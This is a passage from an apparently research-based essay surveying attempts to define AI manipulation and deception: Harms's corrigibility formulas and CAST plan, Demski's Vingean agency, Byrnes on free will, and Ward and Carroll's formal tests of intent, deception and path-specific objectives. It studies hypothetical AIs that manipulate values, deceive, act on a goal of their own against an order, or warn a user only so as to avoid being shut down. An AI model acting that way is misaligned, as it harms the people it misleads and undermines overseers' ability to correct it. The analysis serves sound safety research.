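power*(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)], with a′ from P(A | x, v′) and d′ from P(D | x, v*, a′)

The first term is unchanged. In the second, her face now shows v* and her action expresses v′, so her face and action no longer always match. This is meant to make the AI ignore her face. Harms notes that designers can't assume the AI is unable to read her values, because in the real world it may be able to, and nobody knows how a policy chosen under a false assumption would behave.

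He doesn't compare the versions on an example, but the queen's kitchen allows it. These scores assume that she always orders her favourite:

| Servants | Original | Without subtraction | With a third set of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruinous | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Spiteful | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Always bring the dish rated 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

Both repairs rank obedience above ruin, but the one with a third set of values still rewards spite because the AI can lower the subtracted term. One reader of Harms's posts suggested subtracting only half of the term. In the same kitchen example, obedience then scores 0.75 and ruin 0.5, but spite scores about 0.93.

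Harms objected that his more complicated repair keeps the minus sign and doesn't feel like a clean account of what power means. He discarded the formalism, keeping it only as a cautionary tale. That decision seems right to me, since each repair fails in a kitchen with three or four dishes, and a capable AI would have far more outcomes to choose from.

### Corrigibility without a formula

Harms still supports the wider plan, *corrigibility as a singular target* (CAST), which is to train an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible. Wilbin, summarising an interview with him, contrasts this with older proposals for an AI that is corrigible but also pursues a useful goal, such as curing cancer. The useful goal gives that AI a reason to resist being switched off. An AI trained under CAST would work on cancer only because someone had asked it to, so an order to stop would not conflict with any other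 goal.

Without a formula, the AI has to learn what corrigibility means from examples. Potham and Harms wrote some for training language models. They replace "corrigible" with an invented word, "anapartistic", because models associate "corrigible" with ethical reasoning and long-term planning. In an example of failure, the person tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank instead, pursuing a goal of its own. In an example of success, the AI finds the refrigerator open, closes it because spoilage can't be reversed, and tells the person in case she had a reason for leaving it open.

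Refusing to write a Holocaust-denial pamphlet also counts as a failure. A purely corrigible AI has no morals of its own, and Harms considers misuse one of the plan's main dangers. Potham and Harms would deal with it by certifying and auditing the people in charge and adding technical limits on what they can order.

One commenter took corrigibility to mean doing what the person currently wants, which would include leaving her values alone if she wants that. Harms disagreed. In his example, he wishes on Monday that he wanted to exercise, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that served his wishes might manipulate him into wanting to exercise by Tuesday. A corrigible AI would follow his instructions and leave his neurons alone, even if his mistrust was unjustified. He also asked whether an AI that obeys wishes should act on what someone writes in a diary. If such an AI trusted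 its own reading of a person's wishes enough, it wouldn't stop when she told it to.

Wei Dai asked how anyone could collect examples of not manipulating people when nobody can define manipulation. He feared that the examples would mix several incompatible ideas, and that the AI would learn a sensible one only by luck. Harms accepted that the examples would start as a hodgepodge. He would choose a narrow set of familiar tasks, list everything that would count as manipulation within them, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. Developers would then gradually widen the set of permitted tasks. The drawback of this caution is that the AI wouldn't give people unwelcome warnings about anything new.

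The plan relies on developers being able to correct their early mistakes. Harms had hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help them find its remaining flaws, so that each version would be more corrigible than the last, like a ball rolling into a basin. He now thinks this may be harder than the image suggests, because two AIs can behave almost identically but be built very differently. The last small improvement in behaviour might therefore require an entirely new design, which could have new flaws. One commenter replied that developers would just have to be careful to land in the basin again after a big change, and another asked how they could tell whether they had.

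Harms also became more pessimistic about testing. A mechanic who stops a grinding noise in an engine can drive the car to find out whether the fault is gone. Developers can't safely do the same with an AI that might take over if the fault remains, so they need a theory of how minds work to know what else to check. He expects that without one, they will keep removing the visible signs of a problem until the AI looks safe, whether or not it is.

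A reviewer of *0. CAST* considered the formula unimportant because developers don't currently build AI from such formulas, and thought the testing problem counts more against current training methods in general than against CAST. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), Jeremy Gillen, who had worked at the same institute as Harms, doubted that attempting CAST would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early try. According to Wilbin, Harms calls the plan "extremely dangerous" and thinks it would be much wiser to slow down the development of more capable AI. Harms also said effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

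## Vingean agency: predictable ends, unpredictable means

Harms's formulas, like the other measures of power, assume a person who wants things and acts to get them. They don't explain why she is an agent and a river or a falling stone isn't. In 2022 the researcher Abram Demski described one answer, which he named *Vingean agency* after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had discussed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself. On this account, a system is an agent to an observer who can predict what it will achieve but not how.

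In Demski's example, Bob watches Alice and believes she knows everything he knows and possibly more. He can't predict her actions, because she may see better ones than he can. He can still predict that they will serve her goal at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He has to know what she wants to predict this, but he has little need to track her beliefs separately from his own. If she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left.

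Suppose Bob then studies Alice until he can predict every step she takes. He no longer needs to think about her goal, so for him her Vingean agency has disappeared, although Alice hasn't changed. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, because the observer and the agent each know things that the other doesn't. An observer can also switch between predicting the steps and predicting only the outcome. Demski understands how ants find the food in his house, but he usually saves effort by assuming that they will find it somehow.

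### The drive to the airport

Demski was following Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier work. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) raised the puzzle. Yudkowsky believes that Garry Kasparov plays better chess than an ordinary grandmaster, but he is too weak a player to see the difference in their moves. He would guess that either man's next move is the best one he can find himself, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief changes only his prediction of how the game will end. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive.

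Entropy can quantify this gap, although the example here is an illustration and not a published definition. Suppose a novice watches a grandmaster play a much weaker opponent. He thinks each of her 30 legal moves is equally likely, and he is 99% sure she will win. He then has log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits of uncertainty about her next move but only 0.08 bits about whether she will win.

| What the novice watches | Uncertainty about the next move | Uncertainty about who wins |
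|---|---|---|
| A grandmaster against a weak player | 4.9 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Two equally matched beginners, ignoring draws | 4.9 bits | 1 bit |
| A recorded game he knows by heart | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Only the first game has unpredictable moves and a predictable result. But some things without goals fit that description too. A reader objected in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* that nobody can predict a single fair coin toss, but anyone can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads. In 1,000 tosses, the share of heads has about a 99.9% chance of being between 45% and 55%. Another reader made the same point about a pinball, which bounces unpredictably off the bumpers and ends up in the hole at the bottom.

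One answer in the comments on *Belief in Intelligence* is that we can work out where the pinball will end up from the odds of each bounce, but we can't predict Kasparov's win from the odds the novice gives each move. If the novice simulated a game by drawing each of Kasparov's moves at random from the 30 he considers possible, the simulated Kasparov would lose to almost anyone competent. To predict the win, the novice has to know that Kasparov is trying to win. Another answer is that nearly every possible sequence of 1,000 coin tosses is close to half heads, so getting one doesn't need an explanation.

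### How small a target

Yudkowsky measured the size of the target in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). We rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and count how many are at least as good as the one that happened:

optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and four are at least as good as the one that occurred, the agent has achieved log₂(1,024/4), or 8 bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, someone who gets the second best of eight outcomes achieves 2 bits. If we count any share of heads between 45% and 55% as equally good and better than the rest, the coins achieve about 0.002 bits.

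Counting outcomes assumes that they would all be equally likely without the agent. If they wouldn't be, we have to add up their probabilities instead, using what we would expect if the agent did nothing or acted in some standard way. The measure then depends on this baseline, just as the penalties for side effects depend on theirs.

Measuring optimization in bits also depends on knowing what the agent wants. Suppose 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence. If a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence, it has achieved 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky's test is whether mentioning the mind shortens the full description of what we observe. Here it doesn't, because specifying the sequence the mind wanted takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses. Saying that a coin wants to land heads doesn't help either if it always does, because "it always lands heads" is shorter. Describing something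 in terms of goals is useful when we can't predict its steps but can predict a narrow result.

A high score isn't always evidence of an agent. One reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a case in which any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits would then be evidence that no optimiser was present, even though chance alone would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

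The more serious drawback for judging a person's control is that the score measures an outcome, not who caused it. If the queen gets her favourite of eight dishes, the result scores 3 bits by her preferences, whether her servants obeyed her order or ignored it and guessed her wish from her expression. Wealth raises a related problem, because a rich woman can hit very narrow targets by hiring people who know how. One of the first commenters on the post asked how the measure would distinguish intelligence from wealth. Yudkowsky left that question for his next post, and said only that he didn't equate intelligence with the number of bits achieved in some arbitrary domain.

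### Copying the grandmaster's move

Demski also pointed out that we can't set the baseline without already knowing which part of a situation is the agent. On the drive to the airport, Yudkowsky could compare his friend's route with random turns at every junction, but he doesn't believe that his friend turns at random. By his actual beliefs, they were nearly certain to arrive, so arriving was no achievement. To get the baseline, he has to single out his friend's goal of reaching the airport and forget it, while remembering everything else about the city.

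In *Meaning and Agency* (2023), Demski proposed a test that uses the observer's honest beliefs. He adapted it from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, which says that a rational person should trust her own future opinions. If she learned that tomorrow she will think rain 70% likely, she should think it 70% likely now. In symbols, for any claim X and probability p:

P_now(X | P_later(X) = p) = p

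As a rule for people this is too strict. Demski points out in *Legitimate Deliberation* that he wouldn't defer to himself in a year's time about what he had for lunch yesterday, and that people also think badly when they are drunk or exhausted. He therefore doesn't require anyone to obey the principle. He uses the same equation to describe a relation, *endorsement*, which may or may not hold between any two sets of beliefs. Bob endorses Alice's opinion about X if

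P_Bob(X | P_Alice(X) = p) = p

Suppose Alice has looked at a coin and Bob hasn't. If Bob learned that Alice was 99% sure it showed heads, he would become 99% sure too, but she has no reason to adopt his 50%. A reader of *Meaning and Agency* noticed that this kind of endorsement, unlike simple agreement, isn't symmetrical. This matters because someone who could endorse only opinions identical to their own could never learn from anyone.

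Demski applies the test to choices to detect agency. The novice doesn't know what the grandmaster will play, but if he were trying to win an identical game and could see her move, he would copy it. He therefore endorses her choices as a way of winning, even if he doesn't share her goal. He may have bet on her opponent and still recognise that her moves are the ones to copy if you want her side to win.

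Averages work for beliefs but not for choices. If Alice must open one of three doors numbered 1 to 3, and Bob calculates that the best door's average number is 2, he may be sure it is the middle door or have no idea which it is. Demski therefore asks directly which option Bob would pick after learning what Alice picked.

Yudkowsky's measure gives a number of bits, while this test gives only a yes or no, but the test can still rank people. If Bob would follow Carol's choice even after hearing Alice's, but wouldn't follow Alice's after hearing Carol's, he considers Carol the better guide.

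This kind of agency still depends on the observer's ignorance. A novice who learns to find better moves than the grandmaster's will stop copying her. Demski said in reply to Byrnes's post that this notion of agency makes sense only to an observer with limited computing power, and that agents disappear as that limit is removed.

### Agents from whose point of view?

Other researchers have tried to make the definition of agency depend less on the observer. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent by its mechanism, roughly as a system that would have behaved differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A simple thermostat still switches it on in the cold, so by itself it fails the test. The thermostat together with the engineers who designed it passes, because they would have designed it differently for a heater that cools. *Agents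 and Devices* instead compares two descriptions of a system, as a "device" that follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs and as an "agent" that pursues a goal. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each is, given the system's behaviour. This is close to Yudkowsky's test of the shorter description, and the result depends on which descriptions the observer starts with.

The *intentional stance* is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. A commenter on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* objected that if agency only means that such predictions succeed, we still don't know why they succeed. The commenter argued that without knowing the mechanism behind their success, we have no grounds for expecting them to keep succeeding in situations the system hasn't met before, which is where people worry about AI.

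The observer matters even more when it is an AI looking after someone. Yudkowsky noted that a powerful enough mind might not need to think of people as having goals, because it could model their brains like the moving parts of a machine. An AI told to preserve the Vingean agency it sees in a person would see less of it as it got to know her better, so it could keep her score high by learning nothing about her.

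Its designers could instead specify an observer, such as an ordinary acquaintance who knows what she wants. But her husband can predict her choices better than a stranger can, so someone would have to decide which observer to use as the standard. Demski suggests that agency might just be Vingean agency from some point of view. That definition is very permissive, since even a thermostat would count as an agent to an observer naive enough to find its actions unpredictable but the resulting temperature predictable.

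### A clever plan for paperclips

If we settle on a reasonable observer, Vingean agency handles some kinds of influence well. An observer who knows that a person wants chocolate becomes more confident that she will get some if the AI truthfully tells her the shop is closed, and less confident if it lies about which shops are open.

The definition does not rule out the paperclip conversion. After the brainwashing, anyone can predict that there will be many more paperclips, even without knowing whether she will buy a factory or lobby a minister. As Byrnes points out, she is still a Vingean agent as long as her plan is clever enough. She also has high optimisation power measured by her new preferences, and anyone who wanted paperclips would benefit from copying her. The mechanical definition counts her as an agent too, because she would change her plan if factories worked differently.

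The conversion may even raise her score. Suppose she was undecided between nursing and carpentry beforehand, so an observer had one bit of uncertainty about which she would choose. After the conversion, her goal is obvious and only her methods are hard to predict. An AI that tried to make her more of a Vingean agent would therefore have a reason to replace her doubts with an obsession.

Suppose we start observing earlier, before the AI spoke to her, when she was set on nursing. An observer who knew only her plan would have predicted a career in nursing and been wrong, while one who knew only that the AI wanted paperclips would have been right. Over the whole period, the AI looks like the agent and she looks like one of its tools, which is much closer to what we mean by manipulation. But starting earlier gives the same result for the unwelcome warning, if the AI is determined that she should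 understand the danger and is good at explaining. An observer who knew the AI's aim could predict that she would understand, and one who knew only her plans could not.

### Causes that don't stop

Byrnes thinks that asking whose goal lay behind an outcome is also how people ordinarily recognise manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that this way of thinking depends on a mistaken idea of free will.

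People often treat their feelings about things as properties of the things themselves, as when they say diapers are gross. Byrnes thinks we do this with surprise too. An animal or a person seems inherently unpredictable, not just because we know too little about it. If it also reliably brings about some result, we say it wants that result. Someone watching a man drink coffee can't foresee the exact movements of his hand but isn't surprised when the coffee reaches his mouth.

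So far this is Demski's pattern. The everyday idea adds that nothing causes our wants, so explaining them can feel like a threat. Someone who learns that a hormone from his empty stomach is making him want lunch may feel a little like a puppet.

On Byrnes's account, we judge an action by tracing its causes back until we reach somebody's free will. If a man presses a button because someone lied to him about what it does, we trace the action to the liar and call the man an instrument. We assign blame the same way, so if someone brainwashes another person into robbing a bank, we hold the brainwasher at least partly responsible.

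In reality, everyone's wishes, including those of the liar and the man he deceived, have causes in their biology and their past. Byrnes concludes that the better we can model a person, the less sense it makes to say that she is expressing her agency, or that we are or aren't manipulating her. A programmer working on a user interface doesn't wonder whether he is letting the software express its agency. Byrnes expects increasingly capable AI to see people in much the same way, as systems that respond predictably to what it does.

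Some of Byrnes's readers rejected his account of what people believe, which he limits to mainstream Western culture. One reader who grew up in that culture regards his choices as his own and also as the result of reasons that an algorithm could follow. This is roughly compatibilism, the view that free will doesn't require uncaused choices. Another reader considers himself most free when the most important explanation for his action ends in his own psychology rather than in his surroundings or someone else's scheming. This test works for the man with the button. But it doesn't distinguish an AI that chose its words to give a woman a new wish from a teacher whose lesson changed her mind, because both can trace the change to what they said.

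Byrnes's conclusion also doesn't follow from the point about free will alone. He acknowledges that people's intuitions about physics are partly wrong too, yet many of them correspond roughly to exact quantities. When a reader questioned him about this, he said he had discussed free will partly to make readers take seriously the possibility that manipulation has no exact definition. We can be nearly certain that socks are real before anyone defines them mathematically, but he thinks we can't assume the same about manipulation.

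The case against an exact definition therefore rests mostly on the candidates he examined and found inadequate, such as Harms's comparison with the null policy, Cannell's empowerment and attainable utility preservation. He also considered game theory, which can explain why people hold one another responsible, since the prospect of punishment encourages good behaviour. But game theory tends to take people's ultimate goals as given, so it offers little help in deciding how they may change one another's goals. These failures are a reason for pessimism, but they don't rule out a definition that nobody has thought of yet.

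### Temperature, thermostats and lies

Byrnes himself raises one reply, using a comparison from Wentworth. Someone who could track every particle in a gas wouldn't need the concept of temperature, yet temperature is a rigorous and very useful quantity. Similarly, we can predict that a helium balloon will rise because it is less dense than air, while someone who tracked every molecule would reach the same prediction with far more work. If concepts that depend on limited knowledge are legitimate in physics, agency may be legitimate too.

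This is a good answer to the claim that a concept must be confused if a perfect model of the world wouldn't need it. It also gives a reason why a capable AI might keep thinking of people as having goals, since doing so saves computation even for a very fast computer. But unlike two thermometers in the same room, two observers of the same person may disagree about that person's agency. As Byrnes says, an exact definition of Vingean agency still wouldn't separate counsel from manipulation, because the brainwashed woman would satisfy it.

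Another reply comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that one can define "X is controlling for Y" mathematically, as a system that pushes an error towards zero, without supposing that X is uncaused. A thermostat set to 20°C measures how far the room is from 20 and acts to close the gap. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* had already used thermostats to argue that Yudkowsky's drive to the airport wasn't strange. We can predict the room's temperature months ahead but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

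Control, unlike Vingean agency, can still be attributed to a system whose workings are fully understood. An engineer who knows every part of the thermostat can still say that it is controlling for 20°C, and can check by opening a window. Byrnes accepts that well-defined notions of optimisation overlap with the everyday idea of wanting, but he thinks it is pointless to argue about whether the everyday idea "really" refers to them. He draws a parallel with Dennett, who defended a compatibilist account of free will in a 1984 book and suggested in a new preface in 2015 that it might have been better to abandon the term.

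The commenter believed that concepts like corrigibility would still be useful and coherent after some repair of this kind. That seems right for wanting. Manipulation is harder, because it can change what a person is controlling for. If somebody turns a thermostat's dial from 20 to 25, it controls for 25 as well as it did for 20. Control theory describes what the thermostat does at either setting, but not who is entitled to turn the dial. A thermostat's owner can answer that question, but a person has to answer it for herself, using the same mind that the AI is trying to change.

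A third reader defined deception without mentioning free will. One party tells another something false or only partly true, and can predict that this will leave the listener with mistaken beliefs. The listener acts on those beliefs, and the result serves the speaker's preferences. Each term describes something that an observer could in principle find in a brain or a computer, and researchers had already formalised definitions of this type. Byrnes replied that any single example can avoid the idea of free will, but that a lifetime of thinking in those terms still affects how we use the words. He thought this example relied instead on the ideas that the speaker was trying to influence what the listener would want, and that an onlooker who sympathised with the listener would disapprove.

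The reader had the stronger argument about lies. The man who presses the button holds a false belief, and we can say so without tracing anyone's will back to its source. The definition also covers an AI that says the shop is closed but doesn't mention the branch round the corner, if the person concludes that she can't buy chocolate anywhere nearby. It doesn't cover an AI that changes someone's values using only accurate information that leaves no false impression. It may therefore not cover Harms's stories about the suffering of pigs, which could all be true.

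One reader who replied to Byrnes tried to cover values as well by appealing to evolution, arguing that our ideas about free will are a precise way of working out whose efforts benefited whom. On this view, persuasion is counsel if it improves the listener's chances of leaving descendants, even if it also benefits the speaker. It is manipulation if it reduces those chances and benefits the speaker. This may help explain where the distinction came from, but few people would accept it as a standard for AI, because an AI that persuaded a contented nun to leave her convent and have six children would count as a wise counsellor.

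### The moon over NASA

Byrnes also asks how people manage to help one another while relying on an idea that he considers incoherent. He compares this to the way the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night. His intuition puts the moon at the wrong distance, but the mistake is harmless, since he could plot routes to the moon for NASA and still have the same impression on his walks.

The comparison worries him because a NASA engineer gets the route right by ignoring that intuition and using physics. An AI that became very good at predicting people might likewise stop using its intuitive picture of them, which includes its idea of manipulation. It could then still believe that manipulation is wrong without that belief ever restricting its plans. He notes that people who become skilled at influencing others generally use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership. The advice in Dale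 Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, for example, could also be described as manipulation.

He sees some hope early on, because a young AI might form the same intuitions about free will as people and get a lot of useful work done before it outgrew them, perhaps enough to end the most dangerous period. He also considered making an AI that is brilliant at engineering but bad at manipulating people, though he expects that a competent superintelligence would eventually learn to manipulate them.

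These predictions concern the brain-like AI that Byrnes studies, and he declines to say whether they apply to language models. Even for brain-like AI, the replies about control and deception weaken them. An accurate model of a person can still contain her beliefs and preferences, just as an accurate model of a gas can contain its temperature. An AI could therefore keep improving its model of her and still recognize that a sentence would leave her with a false belief. If a true sentence would change what she cares about, the improved model would predict the change more precisely, but that wouldn't settle whether the AI should say it.

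Byrnes ends by saying he isn't sure why he should want to avoid manipulation, for people or for AI, if the idea of not being manipulated is confused. He suspects that the answer won't change ordinary life much, and leaves the question for a later post.

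## Defining manipulation by what the AI is aiming at

Under another group of definitions, influence is manipulative when the AI chose it for its effect on what a person believes or wants. Suppose two assistants give someone the same true warning, that shutting down now will corrupt her files. One is trying to protect the files, while the other only wants to keep running. The warning has the same effect on her in both cases, so both assistants would be classified the same way under a definition that measures the effect, although most people would trust only the first.

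Using such a definition requires finding out what the AI is aiming at and deciding which aims are a problem, but not deciding which values she ought to have.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts earlier definitions of manipulation by four features. It focuses mainly on AI that manipulates people without its designers intending it to.

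| Feature | Meaning | Formal version | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person raises the AI's reward in training | A path in a causal diagram | Misses manipulation copied from training data |
| Intent | The AI acts on some reasoning or plan about the effect | Several, with no consensus | Hard to check without knowing how the AI models the world |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her | Only rough proxies | Nobody knows how much she must be unaware of |
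| Harm | She would have been better off if the AI had not acted | A comparison with a baseline | Somebody has to say which changes are bad |

Incentives are the easiest to find, because they appear in the causal diagram as a path from the AI's action, through the person, to the AI's reward. But an AI can have an incentive and never act on it, perhaps because it had too little training to discover how. It can also manipulate without an incentive, since language models learn from novels and web pages in which people manipulate one another.

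Requiring intent rules out flukes, such as an AI that tries a random action during training and happens to mislead someone. Intent also matters in law. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses how the Act covers manipulative techniques only when they are used "purposefully", and proposes interpreting that word in terms of incentive, intent and covertness. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other places to look for intent, such as the designers' or user's intentions, the product's purpose, or the effects someone could have foreseen. A standard based on foreseeable effects, as in negligence, does not depend on what the AI was aiming at.

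Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. If a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when she accepts it and coercion when she doesn't. Covertness is hard to measure because people may be wrong about what a system did to them, and asking whether it changed them encourages them to say yes. Few people understand how recommender systems work, so almost everything these systems do could count as covert.

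More recent work looks at whether the AI hides its goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that warns users about manipulation, defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. It cites experiments by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the chatbots which tactics to use. This definition rightly excludes the philosophy lesson, because the student knows what the teacher is trying to do. But it would also exclude an AI that openly announced that it wanted everyone to make paperclips, whatever tactics it used to convert them.

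Defining manipulation by harm is no easier. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations because people rarely bother to opt out. The result may be good, but it comes from inertia rather than judgement. Some researchers avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a program that picks maths exercises to improve a pupil's understanding would then be manipulative by design, and that it would be useless if it stopped trying to influence the pupil.

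### Would it still act if it already had the result?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in a way that can be calculated. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

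In general, an AI that followed policy π intended an outcome O if, for some alternative policy π̂,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with O fixed as it would be under π]

where U is the AI's utility. O may be part of a set of outcomes that the AI intended together, but the set must be the smallest that makes the inequality true. This keeps side effects out. The full definition also restricts O to the circumstances in which the AI's choice made a difference.

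Under this test, the two assistants intended different things. Suppose the effort of warning the person lowers either assistant's score by 0.1, and she will wait if she hears the warning and shut the AI down if she doesn't. The assistant that wants to keep running gets 10 if she waits and 2 if she doesn't, so it scores 9.9 by warning her and 2 by staying silent. If she were certain to wait anyway, it would score 10 by staying silent, which is better than warning her, so it intended her to wait. The other assistant gets 10 if she knows about the files when she makes her decision, whatever that decision is, and 0 if she doesn't know. It would still score 0 by staying silent even if she were certain to wait, so her waiting was a side effect. If she were certain to know about the files, it would score 10 by staying silent, so it intended her to know.

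However, an AI can intend to influence someone without manipulating them. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a recommender earns a point whenever a user watches something. It can show her whichever of comedy or drama she prefers, or something addictive that she will watch regardless of her preference. They show that the recommender intends her to watch when it picks the addictive material. By the same calculation, it also intends this when it shows her what she likes. The definition identifies what the AI is aiming at, but someone still has to say which aims, or which means of reaching them, are illegitimate.

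The calculation requires the AI's utility and beliefs, which are rarely available. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version that uses only behaviour. Observers guarantee the outcome and see whether the AI changes what it does. They prove that this gives the same answer as the calculation for an AI that always acts optimally and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. In tests, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

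Another conversation shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the request look more dangerous, but a naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Auditors testing for manipulation would often have this problem, because the obvious way to guarantee that a person believes something is to tell the AI that she already does, which gives the AI new information about her.

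### Lies and false beliefs

Combining intent with belief gives a formal definition of deception. The definition comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward and other colleagues, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and apply it to small games. A speaker deceives a listener about a claim if:

- the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision
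- the listener believes the claim, and it is false
- the speaker doesn't believe it.

They define belief by behaviour too. Someone believes a claim if she acts as she would after observing that it was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false.

In one game, an army is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It defends or retreats, and an enemy sees this and decides whether to attack. Attacking benefits the enemy only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its strength, which for a weak army is retreating. If a weak army retreats, the enemy attacks and the army gets 1. If it defends, the enemy believes it is strong and doesn't attack, so the army gets 2. A weak army would retreat and get 3 if the enemy were certain not to attack, so it defends in order to prevent the attack.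 The enemy also acts on a false belief that the army doesn't share, so the army has deceived the enemy.

These conditions don't require the speaker to have caused the false belief. This makes the definition broad, but it also lets it cover the case of the closed shop. Suppose the AI wants a person to stay at home, truthfully tells her that the shop has closed, and knows that she wrongly believes there is no other branch. If she would have gone to the other branch had she known of it, the AI deceives her by this definition. An AI with no stake in where she goes would not deceive her by keeping quiet about the other branch.

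This definition does not cover a change in values that leaves no false belief behind, and neither does the informal definition of deception that one of Byrnes's readers proposed.

### Cutting the path through her mind

Designers can also try to remove the incentive to manipulate. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They train the AI on only the part of its reward that doesn't pass through the person's beliefs, instead of trying to write a reward for the right beliefs.

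Suppose a film service earns reward for every hour a woman watches, tonight and next month. Its recommendation affects the reward along two paths:

recommendation → hours tonight → reward

recommendation → her tastes → hours next month → reward

It can recommend a documentary she would enjoy or a series that would leave her craving more of the same. The *path-specific objective* calculates next month's hours as if her tastes had developed without the recommendation:

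| | Tonight | Next month, with the tastes it gives her | Ordinary total | Next month, with the tastes she would have had | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Series | 5 | 12 | 17 | 4 | 9 |

An ordinary recommender picks the series because it changes her tastes. Under the path-specific objective, changing her tastes adds nothing to the recommender's utility, so it picks the documentary. Ward and colleagues later proved that an AI can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from the AI's decision through that outcome to its utility, so removing that path also removes the intention.

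Designers still have to say how her tastes would have developed. They can simulate a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how tastes drift, or assume her tastes stay as they are now. The result is again a baseline, but the AI incurs no penalty when her real tastes depart from it. Experiments generally can't measure path-specific effects over more than one step, because nobody can make a recommendation fill her evening without also affecting her tastes, so designers need a simulation they trust.

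The path-specific objective doesn't require the AI to keep the delicate part fixed. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the robot could push him into the river. An ordinary robot pushes him in. A robot with the path-specific objective takes the long way, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, an assistant could respond to a woman's new interests without having any reason to produce them.

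### Changed by accident

A recommender can still change the viewer's tastes when it has no incentive to do so. Suppose the series is also the better choice tonight and scores 7 for tonight instead of 5. Its path-specific total rises to 11, so the recommender picks it, and her tastes change as much as they would have under the ordinary objective.

Farquhar and colleagues simulated users who became more interested in whatever a recommender showed them. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in their tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but the drift continued. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because an accurate recommender repeatedly shows each user the same topics.

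The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and independently while others try to influence them from many directions. They add that this could fail if the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise him. The argument could be weaker still for people who consult an AI all day and come to leave much of their thinking to it.

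An AI can also reduce people's abilities without aiming to. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager until other staff can hardly arrange their own work. The assistant isn't trying to obstruct them and may have no information about them. A definition based on aims would count neither the assistant nor the recommender as manipulative. That is reasonable if the question is whether they manipulated anyone, but it does little to help the people affected.

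### When the AI can move the yardstick

Cutting a path assumes the designers know which values to use in scoring what remains. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when those values can change. In its model, a person has a *cognitive state* θ, which includes her beliefs, preferences and emotions. Each state has its own reward function for judging the AI's actions, and those actions can move her from one state to another.

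In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, which earns a rating of 0. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at 100. Converting him earns a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three. An AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person can move from one cognitive state to another but not back. If the AI can achieve a higher average rating after the change than before it, a long enough planning horizon always gives it an incentive to cause the change.

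They compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose ratings count:

| Ratings that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
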